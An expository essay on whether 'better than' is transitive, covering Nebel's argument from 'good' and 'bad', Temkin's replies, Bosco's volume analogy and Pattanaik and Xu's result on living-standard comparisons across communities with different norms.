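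Persson, in *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of "Better/Worse than"*, also argued that internal features could produce failures of transitivity, because two outcomes can have exactly the same value but differ in the features that give them that value. Temkin replied that he saw no reason to revise his account.

Fixed scores and comparative values can rank every pair of outcomes the same way. Muñoz shows that we can turn any rule for comparing lists of scores into a comparative one by giving the better outcome in each pair a value of 1 and the other 0. If a theory of value consists only of its rankings, the two descriptions differ only in notation. Muñoz tentatively prefers fixed scores, because a person's happiness is one of the good things about an outcome whatever we compare that outcome with. The same cycle occurs on either description, so the choice between them doesn't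 affect transitivity.

### What "better" means

Another defence of transitivity, from the philosopher John Broome, is that "better" is a comparative, like "taller" or "heavier", and that comparatives are transitive because of what they mean. If so, anyone who says that A is better than B, B than C and C than A has misused the word.

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, Nebel (2018) sets out the linguistic theory that makes this attractive. On one common account, "tall" relates a person to degrees of height, and someone is tall if their height reaches a standard set by context. If "good" works like this, anything better than a good thing must also be good, and anything worse than a bad thing must be bad.

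Nebel uses the rule about bad things to attack spectrum arguments without assuming transitivity. The first outcome combines one year of agony with enough ecstasy, say three years, to make the whole neither good nor bad. Each later outcome has the same three years of ecstasy, but the pain lasts twice as long as in the one before and is slightly milder. The fourth outcome, with eight years of severe pain, is surely bad. If every step makes things worse, all the later outcomes are bad too, including the last, which combines more than 33 million years of very mild pain with the ecstasy. But according to the spectrum argument, the first outcome is worse than the last. The first outcome would then have to be bad as well, which contradicts the assumption that it is neutral.

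A defender of cycles must therefore say either that an outcome worse than a bad one need not be bad, or that the outcomes in a cycle are either all bad or all not bad. The first claim makes it hard to see what "bad" means, and the second gives the wrong answer here. The argument is powerful against anyone who wants to accept cycles and keep the ordinary use of "good" and "bad", but weaker against someone who thinks that outcomes are only ever better or worse than particular alternatives.

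Temkin allows that "better than" may have a use that is transitive by definition. He is interested in another use, in which A is better than B if, from an impartial perspective and considering everything relevant, there is most reason to rank A as more desirable. Whether that relation is transitive depends on how reasons work, and he argues that the meaning of a word cannot settle this.

Bosco replies that different considerations can decide different pairs without threatening transitivity. Someone who knows no formulas for volume can still compare the volumes of a mixed collection of objects. They can compare the base edges of two square-based prisms of the same height, the weights of two objects made of the same material, and the amounts of water displaced by two waterproof objects. The relevant facts change from pair to pair, but "has a greater volume than" remains transitive because all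 three methods track the same quantity.

On this view, an apparent cycle is a sign that one of our principles is wrong. Suppose we judged the size of prisms of equal height by the length of their bases' edges. A prism whose base is a square with edges of 1.25 metres would seem larger than one whose base is a regular hexagon with edges of 1 metre, but the square's area is about 1.56 square metres and the hexagon's is about 2.60. If both prisms were made of the same material, the hexagonal one would be heavier. Bosco suspects that we make a similar mistake when we follow the narrow person-affecting principle, which attaches importance to who in particular is better off.

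The analogy shows how an order could hold even when the considerations change, but it assumes what is in dispute. We know that objects have volumes, and we can check the three methods against a formula. We have no formula for the goodness of outcomes, and Temkin doubts that there is always a single quantity for the principles to measure.

The word "better" may also cover more than one relation. Bosco compares it to "fairer". King David may be fairer (more handsome) than Solomon, and Solomon fairer (more just) than the US government, but nobody would infer that David is fairer than the US government.

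We can split the judgements about Parfit's populations in the same way. From best to worst, the order is A-plus, A, B under "better for the original people" and B, A-plus, A under "better in total". Each relation is transitive, and the cycle appears only if we take A-plus over A and A over B from the first and B over A-plus from the second.

Temkin also considers this response. If the three judgements don't share a single "better than" relation, they don't violate transitivity, because it doesn't apply to them. But he thinks this would cause much the same practical and theoretical difficulties as giving up transitivity. We still couldn't infer from A over B and B over C that we should choose A over C. Someone choosing among the three populations would still need to know which relation to follow.

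### Living standards and local norms

Economists meet a similar conflict when they compare how well people live in different places. Pattanaik and Xu (2007), in *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings*, study comparisons based on functionings, which are things a person manages to do or be, such as being healthy or educated. They consider two principles:

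- Weak dominance: someone who has more of every functioning than another person has a standard of living at least as high, wherever the two live.
- Minimal relativism: the comparisons must show at least some respect for differences between people's own evaluations or between the norms of their communities.

Pattanaik and Xu find that the two principles, though both sound modest, are incompatible if the comparisons must also be complete, transitive and continuous. Continuity means that a ranking can't reverse when someone's functionings change by an arbitrarily small amount.

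Suppose people in the village of East count health twice as much as education, and people in the village of West count education twice as much as health. Ann and Bob live in East, and Cara and Dan live in West.

| | Village | Health | Education | Score by local norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | East | 6 | 2 | 14 |
| Bob | East | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Cara | West | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Dan | West | 2 | 6 | 14 |

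If we respect local norms within each village, Ann lives better than Bob, and Dan lives better than Cara. If Cara had slightly more health and education, she would live at least as well as Ann by dominance. This holds however small the addition, so by continuity Cara lives at least as well as Ann without it. The same argument with a small addition for Ann shows that Ann lives at least as well as Cara, so the two live equally well. Bob and Dan live equally well for the same reason. Ann therefore lives better than Bob, who lives as well as Dan, who lives better than Cara, who lives as well as Ann, and no scores can fit this loop.

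We can avoid the loop by giving up any one of the requirements. If everyone uses the same weights, the loop disappears, but local norms no longer play any role. If we rank all four people by the scores in the last column, we violate dominance. With 6.1 for health and 2.1 for education, Cara would score only 10.3, still far below Ann, who would have less of both.

If we give up continuity, local norms can have very little influence on the ranking. For example, we could rank people by health plus education and use the locally favoured functioning only to break ties. This order is transitive and respects dominance. Ann and Cara both have a sum of 8, and Ann ranks higher because East favours health. But if Cara's health improves by a thousandth of a point, she overtakes Ann.

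The remaining option is to let the weights depend on the comparison, using a village's norms to compare neighbours and equal weights to compare people from different villages. This method is continuous and respects both dominance and local norms, but it can produce a full cycle. Suppose Cara has 6.1 and 2.1, and Dan has 1.9 and 5.9. Ann lives better than Bob by the norms of East, Bob better than Dan by equal weights, Dan better than Cara by the norms of West, and Cara better than Ann by equal weights.
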